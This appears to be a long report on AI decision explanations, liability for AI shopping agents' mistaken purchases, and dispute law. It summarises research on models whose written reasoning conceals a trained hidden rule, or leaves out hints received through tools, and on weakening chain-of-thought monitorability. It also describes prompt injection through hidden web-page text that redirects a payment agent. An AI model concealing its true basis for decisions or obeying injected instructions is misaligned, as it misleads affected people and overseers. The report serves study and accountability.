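Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, show that a model's written reasons can leave out the actual basis for its decision. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to decide loan applications by a hidden rule: approve an applicant only if the new loan would pay off one the bank already owned. Who owned the old loan should have had no bearing on the decision. The model followed the rule for every new applicant, but its written reasoning justified each decision by the applicant's income, credit score and debts. When the researchers changed only which loan the applicant would pay off, the decision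 reversed, and the written reasoning nearly always drew the opposite conclusion from the same finances.

The researchers trained the model to behave this way and chose borderline applicants, for whom either decision looked reasonable. Their result isn't evidence that ordinary lending agents hide rules, and they didn't try the loan test on larger models. But it does mean a refused borrower or a regulator can't rule out a hidden rule by reading a sensible explanation. Changing one fact in the application and running it again would have exposed the model's rule.

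Models also leave things out without any such training. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models hints about a user's preferences, such as political views. Some hints were in the user's message, and others were in emails or notes that a tool supplied. The researchers checked whether a model that followed a hint also wrote that it was tailoring its answer. Every model disclosed the tailoring less often when the hint came through a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. The problem persisted even in the largest model, which had 1.6 trillion parameters, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably solve it.

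The questions asked for opinions and did not involve refusing anyone. The finding still matters for agents that make decisions about people, because they get much of their information through tools, which is how the landlord's agent found its news story. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also reports wrong or incomplete reasoning when no hints were planted, so the problem is not limited to artificial tests.

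*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) studied eleven models and found that their written reasoning was still revealing when they had to work something out, such as a calculation, to use a hint. An agent that compares ten bank statements may therefore have to write down much of what it does, but it needs no such working to reject a tenant because of one line in a news story.

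This reassurance weakens as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a maths problem models could solve with no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor Astra through its reasoning. OpenAI researchers expect the problem to grow as models become more intelligent, according to the company's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability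 across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Larger models may therefore write better explanations while their written reasoning becomes weaker evidence of what they did.

The company that has to explain an AI agent's refusal may not have the agent's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews AI companies' documentation, finds that OpenAI gives its customers only summaries of the reasoning and that some Anthropic models omit it by default.

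A company can instead test the explanation without access to the model's internal workings. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the bank BNY do this with tests like those for scoring models. They change a factor that the language model named, or keep it and remove other changeable information, and see whether the decision changes. However, these tests apply to single decisions, and an agent's refusal may result from dozens of steps.

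### When the model explains fixed rules

Fixed rules avoid much of this difficulty because anyone can work out exactly why they led to a refusal. The language model only has to explain the result, but the reason it gives can be true and still not help the person.

Suppose a family applies for public housing in the United States. Their assets are above the $100,000 limit, and they also own a home they could live in. Either fact is enough to bar them. When Gemma-4-12B, a fairly small Google model, explained this refusal, it mentioned only the assets. The family could bring their assets below the limit, apply again and be refused again because of the home.

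The example comes from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026), a study of 20 language models. Three of the study's seven sets of rules cover US food assistance, public housing and student aid, and the other four control access to computer systems. For each refusal, a model received the rules, the application and the decision, and usually had to explain the decision in two to four sentences. Arunkumar V collected 141,750 explanations and used software to check whether acting on each one could reverse the refusal, a property the study calls recourse validity.

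To define it, let R₁, R₂ and so on be the separate reasons for a refusal. Each is a smallest set of facts that is enough for a refusal by itself, leaving aside what the person is asking for. Let C be the facts in the explanation that the person could change without asking for something else. Then:

acting on the explanation can reverse the refusal if, and only if, C shares at least one fact with every R

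For the family, R₁ is their assets and R₂ is their home. The explanation gave only the assets, so C has nothing in common with R₂ and the refusal stands. One reason is enough only when it overlaps with all the others. This was the case in one of the computer systems, where every reason involved the person's role. Under the other six sets of rules, at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons had no single reason that was enough.

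This is why checking an explanation for correctness does not help when several reasons apply. "Your assets are too high" and "Your assets are too high and you own a home" are both true, but the family learns what they need to know only from the second. Arunkumar V measured how well different checks distinguished usable explanations from useless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. A check for a correct reason scored 0.93 on the smaller models' explanations when only one reason applied, but 0.49 across all 20 models when several did.

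Language models used as judges had the same problem when they were asked the wrong question. Three judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct or nearly correct, but those ratings were little better than chance at identifying the usable ones. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. A company would therefore have to test a judge on cases with known answers before using it.

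The more capable models did much better. Five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave usable explanations for 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, while open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters did so for 23% to 70%. Letting four open models reason before answering raised their scores from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%. But all the models did worse as the number of separate reasons grew.

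| Separate reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Small open models told to name every rule | Open models that reason first | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

When a refusal had four or more reasons, a person had to change 4.5 facts on average to reverse it. If benefit agencies listed at most four reasons, as the US commentary on credit notices suggests, some families would fix everything on their list and still be refused.

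The most effective simple instruction was to name every rule that caused the refusal. It raised the success rate of the 14 open models with room to improve by 14 to 61 percentage points. Asking models to write to the person at any length helped most of the smaller ones, mainly because they wrote more. Asking what the person should change made almost no difference in the three models that Arunkumar V tried it on. Those three did best, averaging 95%, when software had already worked out every reason and gave them the list.

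The models also needed access to the rules. Without them, the strongest open model's score fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on public housing. A chatbot that is told only that an application failed is therefore a poor source of reasons.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the measure counts an explanation as usable if some change to the facts it gives would reverse the refusal, whether or not the explanation suggests that change. Arunkumar V asked three of the smaller models what the person should change, then applied their advice exactly as written. The advice reversed the refusal in only 17% to 21% of cases. Some people can't change the outcome, for instance because the rules exclude them for their immigration status. The study did not measure whether models tell them so.

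The applications were artificial combinations of facts, so the results do not show how many real families get useless explanations. The study concerns recourse, but a full list of reasons also matters for contestation. If the housing agency had confused the family with other people who owned a home, an explanation that mentioned only the family's assets would have hidden the mistake.

### When the model puts computed reasons into words

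In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used past loans to test whether three commercial language models could copy a computed ranking of the factors behind a credit model's prediction, such as one based on Shapley values. The language models made one mistake in 3,000 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Past 2 Months" in the name of a factor that covered the past two years.

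The same models did badly when they had to work out the ranking themselves from the borrower's details and the predicted risk. Their four main factors matched the computed ones 6% to 23% of the time on average, while picking four of the 24 factors at random would have matched about 17%. Two worked examples helped, but the best average was only 52%. A lender that skipped the computation and asked a language model for the main reasons would get a plausible list of mostly wrong factors.

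Copying a list of factors is easier for a model than explaining them in prose. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five models the three most important factors behind each of 400 predictions about credit, jobs and education, and asked for an explanation in ordinary prose. The models nearly always stated a person's details correctly, but some got the direction of a factor's effect wrong.

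| Model | Factors with the right direction |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% |

Most of these errors presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call them "plausible falsehoods". In one set of employee records, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a weakness in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had this much experience, so the model got the direction of the most important factor right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. A woman who believed the letter might have spent years trying to change something that had helped her.

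The two most accurate models showed no significant differences in accuracy between groups. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the race of law school applicants, it assured non-white applicants more often than white ones that race had played no part, which left less room to discuss their applications. Hiding details such as race from the model mostly prevented this, but it did not stop weaker models from making factual errors.

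### Writing a notice that a person can act on

A notice is safest when software works out the reasons and the language model only puts them into words. A housing agency's software could list every rule that barred the family, have a model write the letter, and check that no rule is missing before sending it. A lender could do the same with computed factors and their directions. Even at Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate, roughly one letter in 25 could contain a mistake if each letter covers three factors. For short notices, the company may not need a language model at all, since using a fixed sentence for each reason avoids the risk of reversing the reason's meaning.

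This doesn't work for an agent that decides based on whatever it finds, because there is no complete list of rules or factors to compute from. One solution is for the landlord's agent only to search for records and note where each fact came from. The decision could then follow a published rule, such as refusing anyone with an eviction in the past five years. The notice would give the rule, the eviction and the source. The agent might still pick the wrong person's eviction, but the applicant could see the mistake and prove it.

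The drawback of splitting the job is that a fixed rule can't account for circumstances its author did not foresee. An applicant who stopped work to care for a parent might do better with an agent that can weigh her explanation, or with a human. If a company lets an agent make such judgments, it should not present the agent's account as the established reason. It could give the applicant the facts the agent collected, and use the decision record to test whether changing the supposed reason changes the result.

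## Who bears the loss when a person's own agent buys or pays wrongly?

In the United States, a person whose AI agent makes a mistake, with no fraud involved, will probably bear the loss if she paid by debit card and the shop won't take the goods back. She has broader rights to dispute a credit card purchase. If a thief stole her card details, she should get nearly all her money back with either card. The law is least clear when a fraudster tricks her own agent into misusing access she gave it. In the EU and UK, shoppers can return most goods bought online without giving a reason, so it often won't matter whose mistake it was.

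Suppose Ruth tells a shopping agent to buy one $80 desk lamp, and it buys ten. She has paid $720 for nine lamps she didn't want. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) gives a similar example: someone asks for five apples, and the agent buys five pounds, or about 20 apples. The paper summarises a symposium that the association, which represents US retail banks, held in autumn 2025 with card networks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. The association's members have an interest in who bears such losses, because they pay when a customer doesn't.

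Like the traveller whose agent bought the wrong ticket, Ruth needs the purchase reversed.

### Paying by debit card

In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its detailed rules, Regulation E, protect people against unauthorised payments from their bank accounts. Under Regulation E, a payment is unauthorised if someone other than the account holder made it without actual authority and the account holder got no benefit from it. Ruth's agent had authority to buy one lamp, so this definition seems to help her with the other nine.

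An exception takes most of that help away. A payment does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it an "access device", which the CFPB defines as a card, code or other means of access to the account. According to CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives someone access and authority is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority. If Ruth lent her daughter the card to buy one lamp and her daughter bought ten, the bank would owe Ruth nothing.

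The commentary's examples of the exception involve a family member and a co-worker, and lawyers disagree about how clearly it covers software. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) reads Regulation E as presuming that a payment is authorised if the consumer gave an agent her credentials, even if the agent went beyond what she intended. The Consumer Bankers Association calls the exception a "trap" for consumers but is uncertain whether it applies to AI agents.

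Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so Ruth could argue that she gave her card details to neither. The bank could reply that she gave them to the company that runs the agent, which is an organisation. If the agent runs on her own computer, the bank could argue that she made the payment herself, using the agent as a tool. Ruth would have a better argument if the card network had issued the agent its own payment code, because she would never have handed over her own card details. No US court appears to have ruled on these arguments as of early December 2026.

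Keeping the lamps would weaken her case further. The association's paper states that the exception for shared access does not apply if the consumer benefited from the payment, but the regulation has the opposite effect. Its definition of an unauthorised payment excludes any payment that benefits the consumer, so she would have a weaker claim if she used the extra lamps than if she left them in the box.

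Ruth can limit future losses by telling her bank that the agent may no longer make payments. Turning the agent off in its own app does not count as telling the bank. Any payment the agent makes after she tells the bank is unauthorised, even though she had given the agent access.

### When a fraudster is behind the purchase

Now suppose that the ten lamps go to a fraudster's address. Ruth's rights depend on how the fraudster got in.

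If the thief built a fake shopping agent and persuaded Ruth to enter her card details, she is protected even though she typed them in herself. The CFPB's commentary treats a payment as unauthorised if the person who made it got the access device from the consumer through fraud. Ruth is also protected if the thief broke into a genuine agent company's systems and stole her details, because she never gave him access.

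A third method, known as prompt injection, is harder to classify. The fraudster could hide an instruction in a web page, which the agent could then read and follow. He never obtains Ruth's card details. The agent she connected to her account makes the payment, so the bank can argue that the agent merely exceeded its authority. Ruth can answer that the fraudster really initiated the payment. The association's symposium left open what happens when someone compromises an agent. It would be strange for Ruth to pay $800 in this case and almost nothing in the other two, since she is no more at fault and could not tell from her bank statement which method the fraudster had used.

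If the payment was unauthorised, Regulation E limits what she can lose. The limits depend on how soon she reports the theft of her card details:

- She owes at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft.
- After that, she can owe up to $500.
- If she has not reported an unauthorised payment within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, she has no cap on later payments that a report would have prevented.

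Even under the $500 limit, the bank can charge her more than the first $50 only for payments that it proves a prompt report would have stopped. If the fraudster made a single $800 purchase before she knew of the theft, she owes no more than $50 even if she takes two weeks to call, because a faster report would not have prevented it. If he keeps buying during those two weeks, she could owe up to $500.

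The bank also has to prove that a payment was authorised. That may be difficult when someone used a stolen card number, but if Ruth's own agent made the payment, the bank may need only to show that she connected the agent to her account.

### Getting the money back during an investigation

Once Ruth reports an error, the bank has 10 business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 calendar days, or 90 for a debit card purchase, but only if it returns the disputed money to her account as provisional credit within the first 10 business days. The bank may hold back $50 if it has reason to believe the payment was unauthorised, so Ruth would have at least $750 to spend while it investigates. It may also ask her to confirm a telephone report in writing, and it need not give the credit if she doesn't do so within 10 business days.

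If the bank finds an error, it must correct it within one business day. If it finds none, it must explain why in writing and tell the customer when it takes the money back. The customer can ask for copies of the documents the bank relied on.

This is much better for the consumer than a credit reporting dispute. A credit bureau can leave a mistaken debt in someone's file for the whole investigation, as in Dana's case, and the delay costs the bureau nothing. A bank that wants more than 10 business days to investigate must first credit the disputed money to the consumer's account, which gives it a reason to finish.

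Provisional credit may not help Ruth if the agent simply made a mistake. Her bank can ask on the first day whether she connected the agent to her account. If she says yes, it can decide that the payment was authorised and close the case without crediting her.

### Paying by credit card

The Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z cap a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, and the card issuer has to prove that the use was authorised. But they define authority more broadly than Regulation E does. A purchase is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority.

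Apparent authority depends on what the cardholder's own conduct would reasonably lead someone else to believe. If Ruth connects an agent to her account at the shop and saves her card there, an order for ten lamps looks genuine to the shop, but an order for 1,000 lamps to be sent to a small flat might not. Goodwin thinks apparent authority arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

Courts have been strict with cardholders who share access in return for something. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 case in which a Connecticut court ruled against a man who received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. He could not claim unauthorised use, even if a different person had made the purchases, because he had benefited. An issuer might argue that Ruth benefits too, since her agent saves her time. The comparison is weak because nobody paid her to take the risk.

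Ruth has a better argument under Regulation Z, which lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed, whether or not her agent had authority to buy them. Goodwin notes that this leaves "more room" to back out of an agent's purchase. Ruth would refuse the delivery, or send nine lamps back unopened, and write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The issuer must acknowledge her letter within 30 days and settle the dispute within two billing cycles, and no later than 90 days. Until then she can withhold the $720, and the issuer may not report it as overdue. This gives her much the same relief as provisional credit, except that the money never leaves her account.

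Ruth could still lose. Regulation Z's official commentary treats delivery of the wrong quantity as an error, but only if the quantity differs from what the buyer and seller agreed on. The shop will say that it received an order for ten lamps and sent ten. To win, Ruth may have to show that the order did not bind her.

| What happened | Ruth's position with a debit card | Ruth's position with a credit card |
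|---|---|---|
| The agent bought ten lamps by mistake | She probably bears the loss unless the shop takes the lamps back | She can dispute lamps she did not accept, but the shop can point to the order |
| A thief stole her card details from the agent company | She owes at most $50 if she reports it promptly | She owes at most $50 |
| Hidden text on a web page made the agent buy ten lamps for a fraudster | Unclear, because she gave the agent access | Unclear on authority, but she can also say that the lamps never reached her |

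### Whether the order binds her

If Ruth had hired a human shopper, the law of agency would determine who bears the loss. A shopper who is told to buy one lamp and buys ten has no actual authority to buy the other nine. If the shop reasonably believed he had that authority, Ruth must pay the shop for them, but she can recover the money from him. If the shop had no good reason to believe it, she owes nothing for the extra lamps unless she later accepts the purchase, for example by using them.

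An AI agent may not be an agent in this sense. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, defines agency as a relationship between persons in which the agent consents to act for the principal. Its commentary treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. On that view, the AI agent's order is Ruth's own, and she has no shopper to recover her loss from.

It would also mean that the software owes Ruth no duty of loyalty, which forbids a human agent from secretly taking money from the seller. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that, if the law does not treat AI tools as agents, their developers may be free to favour shops that pay them. Ruth's agent might choose a shop that sells lamps in packs of ten because the shop pays the agent's developer a commission. Hiding this payment could still be a deceptive practice under consumer protection law, but Ruth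 would be unlikely to discover it.

Ruth could sue the company behind the agent. Participants in the symposium doubted that many people would sue over small sums, because suing costs too much and online services often require arbitration and bar class actions. Product liability law fits poorly because it mainly covers injury and property damage, and Ruth has lost only money. If she assembled the agent herself from free software, there may be no company to sue.

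### Undoing an error under section 10

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, contains two relevant rules written long before today's AI agents. Under the first, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human looked at what they did. Ruth therefore can't get out of the order just because her software dealt with the shop's software while she was asleep.

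The second rule, in section 10, lets an individual undo an error she made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. Once she learns of the error, she must promptly tell the other side that she did not mean to be bound by it. She must also take reasonable steps to return what she received, and she must not have used it or gained anything from it. The parties can't waive this right by contract.

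Section 10 fits a person who types 10 instead of 1 on a website that takes the order at once. It fits Ruth less well, partly because it refers to an error "made by the individual", and her agent made this one. She could reply that if the agent is only her tool, its mistakes are hers, just as its orders are. The argument is consistent, but a court might reject it on the ground that the drafters had human mistakes in mind.

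The other difficulty is that most online shops show the quantity and total before the buyer confirms, which is an opportunity to correct the error. Only the agent had that opportunity, but if a court decides that is enough, Ruth loses under section 10, however carefully she returns the lamps. A shop could protect such buyers by pausing unusually large agent orders and emailing the human, but section 10 does not require this.

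### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Courts have been more willing to hold a company to its own software's statements. In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after the trip. Air Canada refused Moffatt the reduction when he claimed it after flying.

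Air Canada argued, among other things, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but it is consistent with the CMA's position that UK businesses answer for their AI agents as they do for employees.

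Ruth can rely on *Moffatt* if the shop's chatbot told her that she could return unopened lamps for free. She might also be able to rely on it if the agent company's software told her that it had ordered one lamp, and she missed the return deadline because she believed that. But a shop will use the same reasoning against her and say that if Air Canada can't blame its chatbot, she can't blame her agent.

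But Air Canada had more control over its chatbot than Ruth has over her agent. It chose what the chatbot was for, could test it on thousands of questions and could correct it. Ruth can do little more than instruct her agent and hope it complies. If Air Canada's control over the software is the reason for holding it liable, that is a stronger reason to hold the company that runs Ruth's agent liable than to hold Ruth liable.

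### What card networks and issuers promise

Card networks go further than the law requires. The Consumer Bankers Association explains that American Express, Discover, Mastercard and Visa all promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorised transactions, which removes even the $50. The networks also let a bank reverse a payment (a chargeback) for problems such as undelivered goods, counterfeits and cancelled orders. A shop may then bear the loss even though it did nothing wrong.

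These promises help most with theft. A zero-liability policy does not determine whether Ruth authorised the purchase of ten lamps, and a chargeback for undelivered goods fails if all ten arrive. American Express has announced a protection for purchases by AI agents. It would give Ruth more protection only if its terms cover an agent's mistakes as well as fraud, and if the company recognises her agent. Such a protection is voluntary, so an issuer can narrow or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a statute.

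Network rules don't apply if the agent pays some other way. The association notes that technology and cryptocurrency companies are building new payment systems that may cost shops less than cards, and that an agent looking for the lowest price could choose one. Ruth might save $2 on each lamp and lose her right to a chargeback without knowing it. It is also uncertain how far Regulation E covers cryptocurrency payments.

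The Consumer Bankers Association's paper concludes that new legislation is unlikely soon and may not be needed, and it suggests that private network rules could fill the gaps. This would suit the association's members, who help shape those rules, but history offers some support for the idea. The networks adopted zero liability to persuade people to use cards, though no law required it. They might cover agents' mistakes for the same reason if shoppers stopped using agents out of fear. The association's later article, *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, compares the present to the period before the 1978 Act and argues that clear liability rules helped electronic payments grow.

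### What a signed mandate proves

A bank that receives a complaint from Ruth may see what her agent spent but not what she authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes this as a central problem for the panel at a banking conference in November.

Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised the same issue in a speech in September. *Fed's Waller Eyes Agentic AI Commerce* (Daly, 2026) reports that he described a shift towards "proving that an agent has the authority to pay on the buyer's behalf". He distinguished agents that help a buyer search from agents that shop and pay on their own, which he warned could make unintended purchases more likely. webindia123's *Agentic commerce could significantly reshape payments as adoption scales* (2026) reports that he also asked who would be liable for an incorrect purchase.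 Neither report records an answer.

Technology companies have concentrated on proving what the shopper approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard, and a Google speaker told a Federal Reserve conference that about 100 partners had joined the work. AP2 relies on mandates, which are records of approval that the shopper signs with a cryptographic key, usually on her phone. In the version Google launched in September 2025, a cart mandate records the exact items and price she approved at checkout, and an intent mandate records the conditions under which the agent may buy while she is away. A separate payment mandate can show the bank that an agent was involved.

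A valid signature proves that someone with Ruth's key approved a text and that nobody has changed it since. This is better evidence than a chat history that the agent company could edit. It does not prove that Ruth held the phone, that she read the text or that the text matched what she meant. Mismatches between the text and her meaning are likely to cause the most disputes, because software may have turned her casual request into the formal terms she signed.

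| What Ruth signed | What it shows about an order for ten lamps |
|---|---|
| One desk lamp, for no more than $100 in total | The agent clearly exceeded its authority |
| Desk lamps, for no more than $80 each | The terms allow the order, although she wanted one |
| A basket of ten lamps for $800, which she approved without reading | She authorised the purchase herself |

Even the first mandate may not get her money back if the agent paid with her debit card. The mandate proves that the agent exceeded its authority, but under the CFPB's commentary a consumer who gave access is fully liable in that situation.

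The mandate could matter much more with a credit card. If the shop received a mandate for one lamp along with an order for ten, it would struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the agent had authority to buy all ten. The mandate would also support Ruth's argument that she and the shop had agreed on one lamp. No court appears to have tested these arguments, and they work only if the protocol sends the mandate's terms to the shop.

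A mandate may be most useful because software can check it before the payment goes through. A bank or shop that enforced the $100 limit would decline an $800 order, which would avoid a dispute over Regulation E. The second mandate would not stop the order because it limits only the price per item, so an agent protects its user better by asking for a total budget.

Asking Ruth to confirm each basket would also prevent many mistakes, but it would weaken her legal position. If she taps "approve" on a screen that shows ten lamps, she has made the purchase herself, and most of the arguments above no longer apply. Klungness, Arruda Rosenthal and colleagues warn in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that existing consumer laws assume a human decided on the transaction. Even a hurried tap would formally satisfy that assumption, so a company that wants to avoid liability has a reason to ask for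 approvals that it knows people won't read.

### How the EU and UK differ

European payment law is similar but protects the account holder somewhat more. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK regulations based on it, the bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the customer of fraud. The customer normally bears at most €50 of the loss from a stolen card in the EU, or £35 in the UK. She loses this protection if she was grossly negligent with her security details, and a bank might argue that giving her password to an unknown agent was grossly negligent. The bank must prove that she authorised the payment, and a record of the card's use is not necessarily enough.

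Neither set of rules has an equivalent of the US provision that makes a consumer fully liable for payments by anyone she gave access to. Ruth's bank in Dublin or Leeds could still argue that she consented through her agent. The EU also requires banks to check a customer's identity for most online card payments above €30, and to tie her approval to the amount and the payee. Unless an exemption applied, Ruth would see a request to approve the full price of ten lamps before any money moved.

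Ruth's strongest right comes from consumer law. In the EU and the UK, a person who buys goods online generally has 14 days after delivery to cancel the purchase for any reason. Ruth could cancel the order and return the lamps for a refund, paying at most the return postage, whether she, her agent or a hidden instruction had caused the mistake. The United States has no general right of this kind for online purchases, so there she would depend on the shop's returns policy.

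Exceptions to the right to cancel include goods made to order, flights, and hotel rooms for particular dates, so the right would not help the traveller whose agent bought a non-refundable $520 ticket. He might do better in the United States if he noticed the mistake in time. For bookings made at least a week before departure, airlines there must generally either let customers cancel within 24 hours for a full refund or offer to hold the fare for 24 hours without payment.

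## Which assumptions of dispute law do AI agents break?

Dispute law rests on seven assumptions, and AI agents strain all of them. Existing rules probably still work when an agent makes it unclear when a decision was made or who made it. They work badly when nobody tells the person about the decision, when the harm comes before an investigation can finish, and when an error spreads into other agents' memories. A separate problem is that banks may lawfully keep some fraud and money-laundering alerts secret.

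### An invented case

In an invented example, Lena Ortiz applies for a flat in Ohio. The landlord's AI agent, supplied by a software company, searches the web for her name and buys a report from a tenant-screening firm. That firm's own agent searches court records and finds a 2023 eviction judgment against another Lena Ortiz. It returns a score of 34 out of 100 and the words "prior eviction". The landlord's agent saves a note, "Lena Ortiz: evicted 2023, high risk", and ranks her 41st of 60 applicants, all within four minutes.

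The landlord looks at the top five and lets the flat to one of them on Wednesday. Nobody writes to Lena. The agents used by the software company's customers share one memory, and over the next month two other landlords' agents read the note and rank her low too.

### One decision at one moment

Most dispute rights start from an event. The FCRA requires a notice after an adverse action, and Colorado's 30 days run from the decision. Lena's case involves a score, a note, a ranking and a landlord who chose someone else, and the landlord could argue that he never decided anything about her.

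That argument would probably fail. The U.S. Code (2011) defines adverse action to include any "action taken or determination" on a person's application that is adverse to her interests. In its guidance for landlords, the FTC includes asking for a co-signer or a larger deposit. Ranking Lena so low that nobody read her application hurt her more than either of those would have. EU law can be read broadly too, since the court in *SCHUFA* treated a score as a decision.

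Timing is harder because the FCRA sets no deadline for a landlord's notice, so nobody could say on which day Lena's became late. If the agent kept her application open and ranked it again for each new flat, the notice might never become late.

A ranking also makes it harder to define a wrong decision. Freiesleben and colleagues define one by comparing a prediction about a person with a fixed threshold, but Lena had no threshold to pass because her rank depended on the other 59 applicants. Correcting her record might have moved her from 41st to 9th, and the landlord would still not have read her application.

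### One identifiable decider

Lena's case fits fairly well into the FCRA's division of duties among furnishers, agencies and users of reports. The FTC's guidance treats a screening company's score or recommendation as a consumer report. Under that guidance, a landlord still owes an applicant a notice if something in her report leads him to investigate further and he refuses her because of what he finds. He therefore couldn't avoid the duty by having his AI agent search the web after it had read the report.

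Working out which agent made the mistake is much harder. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected complete logs of 220 failed tasks from three agent systems. Experts marked the component responsible for each failure and the step where it went wrong. An AI tool given the full logs and the correct answer to each task identified the right component in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When the logs omitted each component's inputs and details of the system's setup, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. The tool ran on models that are now at least a year old, so current ones may do better.

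Sometimes there is no single right answer about which agent is at fault. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that correcting any one of several steps might have prevented a failure, and follows a convention of blaming the earliest. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later component if its job was to catch the mistake. The screening firm's agent, which matched Lena to the wrong judgment, is at fault under the first rule, but the landlord's agent is at fault under the second if its instructions included checking dates of birth.

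Lena can dispute the record without settling who was to blame, because the screening firm must check it either way. If she sued for damages, she would probably have to show what each company did wrong.

### A file of facts to correct

If the screening firm kept the court record, Lena can ask for her file and dispute the entry, as Dana did with the phone debt. She has no such right over what the landlord's agent found through its own web search. The U.S. Code requires disclosure of the nature of such outside information only for consumer credit, and the stricter rule on court records applies only to reports for employment.

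The agent's note would be awkward to correct even if she had a copy. "Evicted 2023" is false, and the court papers would prove it if they gave the other woman's date of birth, but "high risk" is an opinion, which Colorado's right of correction, for example, does not cover.

European law goes further. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the EU held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, so a tenant in Dublin could probably obtain the note. The right to correct data did not let the candidate improve his answers afterwards, but the Court said it does cover errors such as mixed-up scripts, which are much like Lena's case.

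### A process that can be rerun

Correcting a fact helps a person most if someone can then find out what the decision would have been with the correct information. Nora's lender could do that with one calculation, but an AI agent may give a different answer each time it is run.

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had four models score the same 572 CVs seven times with identical instructions. For each job, they took the five candidates with the highest average scores and counted how many were missing from the top five in a single run.

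| Model | Type | Top-five candidates missing from a run, on average | Verdicts of "fit" or "not fit" that differed from the usual one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Language model | 30% | 5.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Language model | 18% | 1.7% |
| JEV | Decision model | 3% | 0.7% |
| Laya | Decision model | 0% | 0% |

A decision model returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Part of the gap arises because the language models' coarser scores produced more ties for fifth place. A candidate who loses a tie still doesn't get an interview.

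Fixing the model's settings does not remove the variation. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a Gemini model with its randomness setting at zero judged which of two AI answers was better for 50 prompts, ten times each. It picked the same answer all ten times for only 80% of the prompts. The overall winner never changed, so a company that checked only the totals would have thought the model was stable.

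Agents add more variation because they also choose their steps. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents averaged between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions when they answered the same question ten times. The web pages may also have changed by the time anyone reruns Lena's application.

One rerun on corrected facts therefore proves little. Ul Haq and colleagues also added a gender, ethnicity or place of origin to the CVs, either directly or through a name. For the two language models, this pushed people out of the top five about as often as running the model again, or less often. A single before-and-after comparison could therefore wrongly suggest discrimination or miss real discrimination.

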